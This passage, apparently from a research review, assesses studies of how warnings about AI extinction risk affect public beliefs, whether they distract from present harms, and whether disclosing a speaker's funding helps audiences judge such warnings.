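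This does not show that audiences ignore a speaker's interests, because neither messenger had an obvious stake in the answer. The two versions also differed by only a few words, and the news articles were reporting research. Attributing the encouraging text to OpenAI would have been a better test.

The alarming texts also reduced people's plans to use chatbots by 9.3 points, while the encouraging ones increased their interest in paying for one by 8 points. This is only slight evidence against the idea that alarming people helps sell AI, because a warning about electricity use doesn't make a chatbot sound powerful.

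*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event in March 2026. Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then raised objections, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the same survey before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly lasting loss of power rose from 50% to 70%.

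These medians make the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved from the 40–60% range to the next one up. The average, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 gave the same answer. Those who knew only a little about the subject changed their estimates most. Nine of these 15 people gave a higher estimate and none gave a lower one. Of the ten who considered themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

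The audience had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title and was already far more worried than the AI researchers whose median answer in 2023 was 5%. People taking the Harvard survey also had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which may have raised their estimates. The survey had no control group, so its results can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of answering the same question twice or wanting to agree with the speaker.

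Soares co-wrote the study of his own talk. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which relies on donors who share its fears, and he had a book to promote. A bookshop co-hosted the event, so the audience almost certainly knew of his interest in the book, but a third of those surveyed still moved towards his view. To measure how much they discounted his arguments, the researchers would have needed a second audience that heard the same talk from someone with no financial interest.

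### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the complaint that warnings of extinction distract people from the harm AI already does. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI's threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone would not affect the result.

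In the first experiment, the extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. They also raised the rating of its capacity to cause present harms by 0.18 points, which should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those harms. In the third experiment the increases were 0.25 and 0.12, although the 0.12 increase was no longer statistically significant after an adjustment for the number of tests.

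In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction thought that present harms would have less impact if they occurred, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This difference just missed statistical significance after adjustment for the 69 hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi had registered in advance. Without the adjustment, three or four of those hypotheses would probably pass the usual 5% test by luck, even if all of them were false. The larger third experiment found no such fall.

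This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people care less about present harms, at least immediately afterwards. But many critics worry more about governments than about newspaper readers. If a regulator moved eight of its 20 discrimination investigators to catastrophic risk, it could end up investigating 40% fewer discrimination cases even though the public was as worried about discrimination as before. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, also concludes that the experiments are evidence against individuals being distracted, but do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

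In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) also question critics' argument about institutions, which is that talk of extinction brings investment into AI and helps technology executives dominate policy debates. Investment in generative AI did grow almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than fear does. Many people outside AI companies also signed the statement on extinction. More investment in AI could pay for work on present harms as well as future ones.

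Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk. The paper lists this affiliation. The paper's objections expose gaps in the critics' argument, but they don't rule out that governments were distracted. Regulators' budgets and staffing before and after the extinction statement of May 2023 would be better evidence for either side.

### Telling accurate speakers from inaccurate ones

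Disclosing who paid for a warning gives listeners information about the speaker but not about the claim. An accurate expert and an alarmist may have the same funder, and listeners who know only that have no reason to trust one more than the other. In a role-playing experiment that Loewenstein and his co-authors describe, people listened to a recording of a doctor recommending a treatment. Those who also heard that he would profit from it trusted him less, although his advice was identical and nothing showed that it was bad.

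Whether such distrust makes people's beliefs more accurate depends on how many speakers exaggerate. Suppose a hazard will cause 100 deaths. An accurate expert forecasts 100 and an alarmist forecasts 200. Both disclose the same funder, and listeners respond by taking 30% off each forecast, which gives 70 and 140. If the funder's experts are split evenly between the two types, the average error falls from 50 deaths to 35. But if nine in ten are accurate, it rises from 10 deaths to 31. Nobody knows what proportion of the people who warn about AI exaggerate.

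Accusations of bias can also make a source less persuasive. For *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) asked 2,144 Americans to discuss with ChatGPT a mistaken belief they held about economic policy. The chatbot had less success in correcting the mistake when participants had first read a short message saying that it was politically biased against them.

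In one of the 2011 experiments, people who received advice only from someone with a conflict of interest barely discounted it, whether or not they knew about the conflict. They gave it less weight when they also had advice from someone without a conflict. But the comparison seemed to help only if both pieces of advice arrived together, labels showed which adviser had the conflict, and the conflicted advice was clearly biased. Journalists could create most of these conditions by printing an AI company's claim beside an independent test of the same model and stating who paid for each.

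Listeners can also check how a speaker's earlier forecasts turned out, such as those about what AI models would soon be able to do. If those forecasts repeatedly failed, that would be a reason to doubt the speaker's warning.

A direct test of disclosure would have to vary both the accuracy of a warning and what readers are told about its funder. Some people would read a sound warning about AI and others an exaggerated one, and half of each group would also learn that an AI company, or a donor who fears AI, had paid for it. If disclosure helps people tell the two warnings apart, it should reduce belief in the exaggerated one more than in the sound one.

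Such an experiment would need many participants. Brodeur and colleagues calculated that they needed 394 people per group to detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between two groups. Detecting an equally small difference between two effects of disclosure takes twice as many people per group, or about 3,150 across four groups. The warning would also have to concern something researchers can check, such as whether a model can break into a particular kind of network, because nobody knows the correct probability of extinction.
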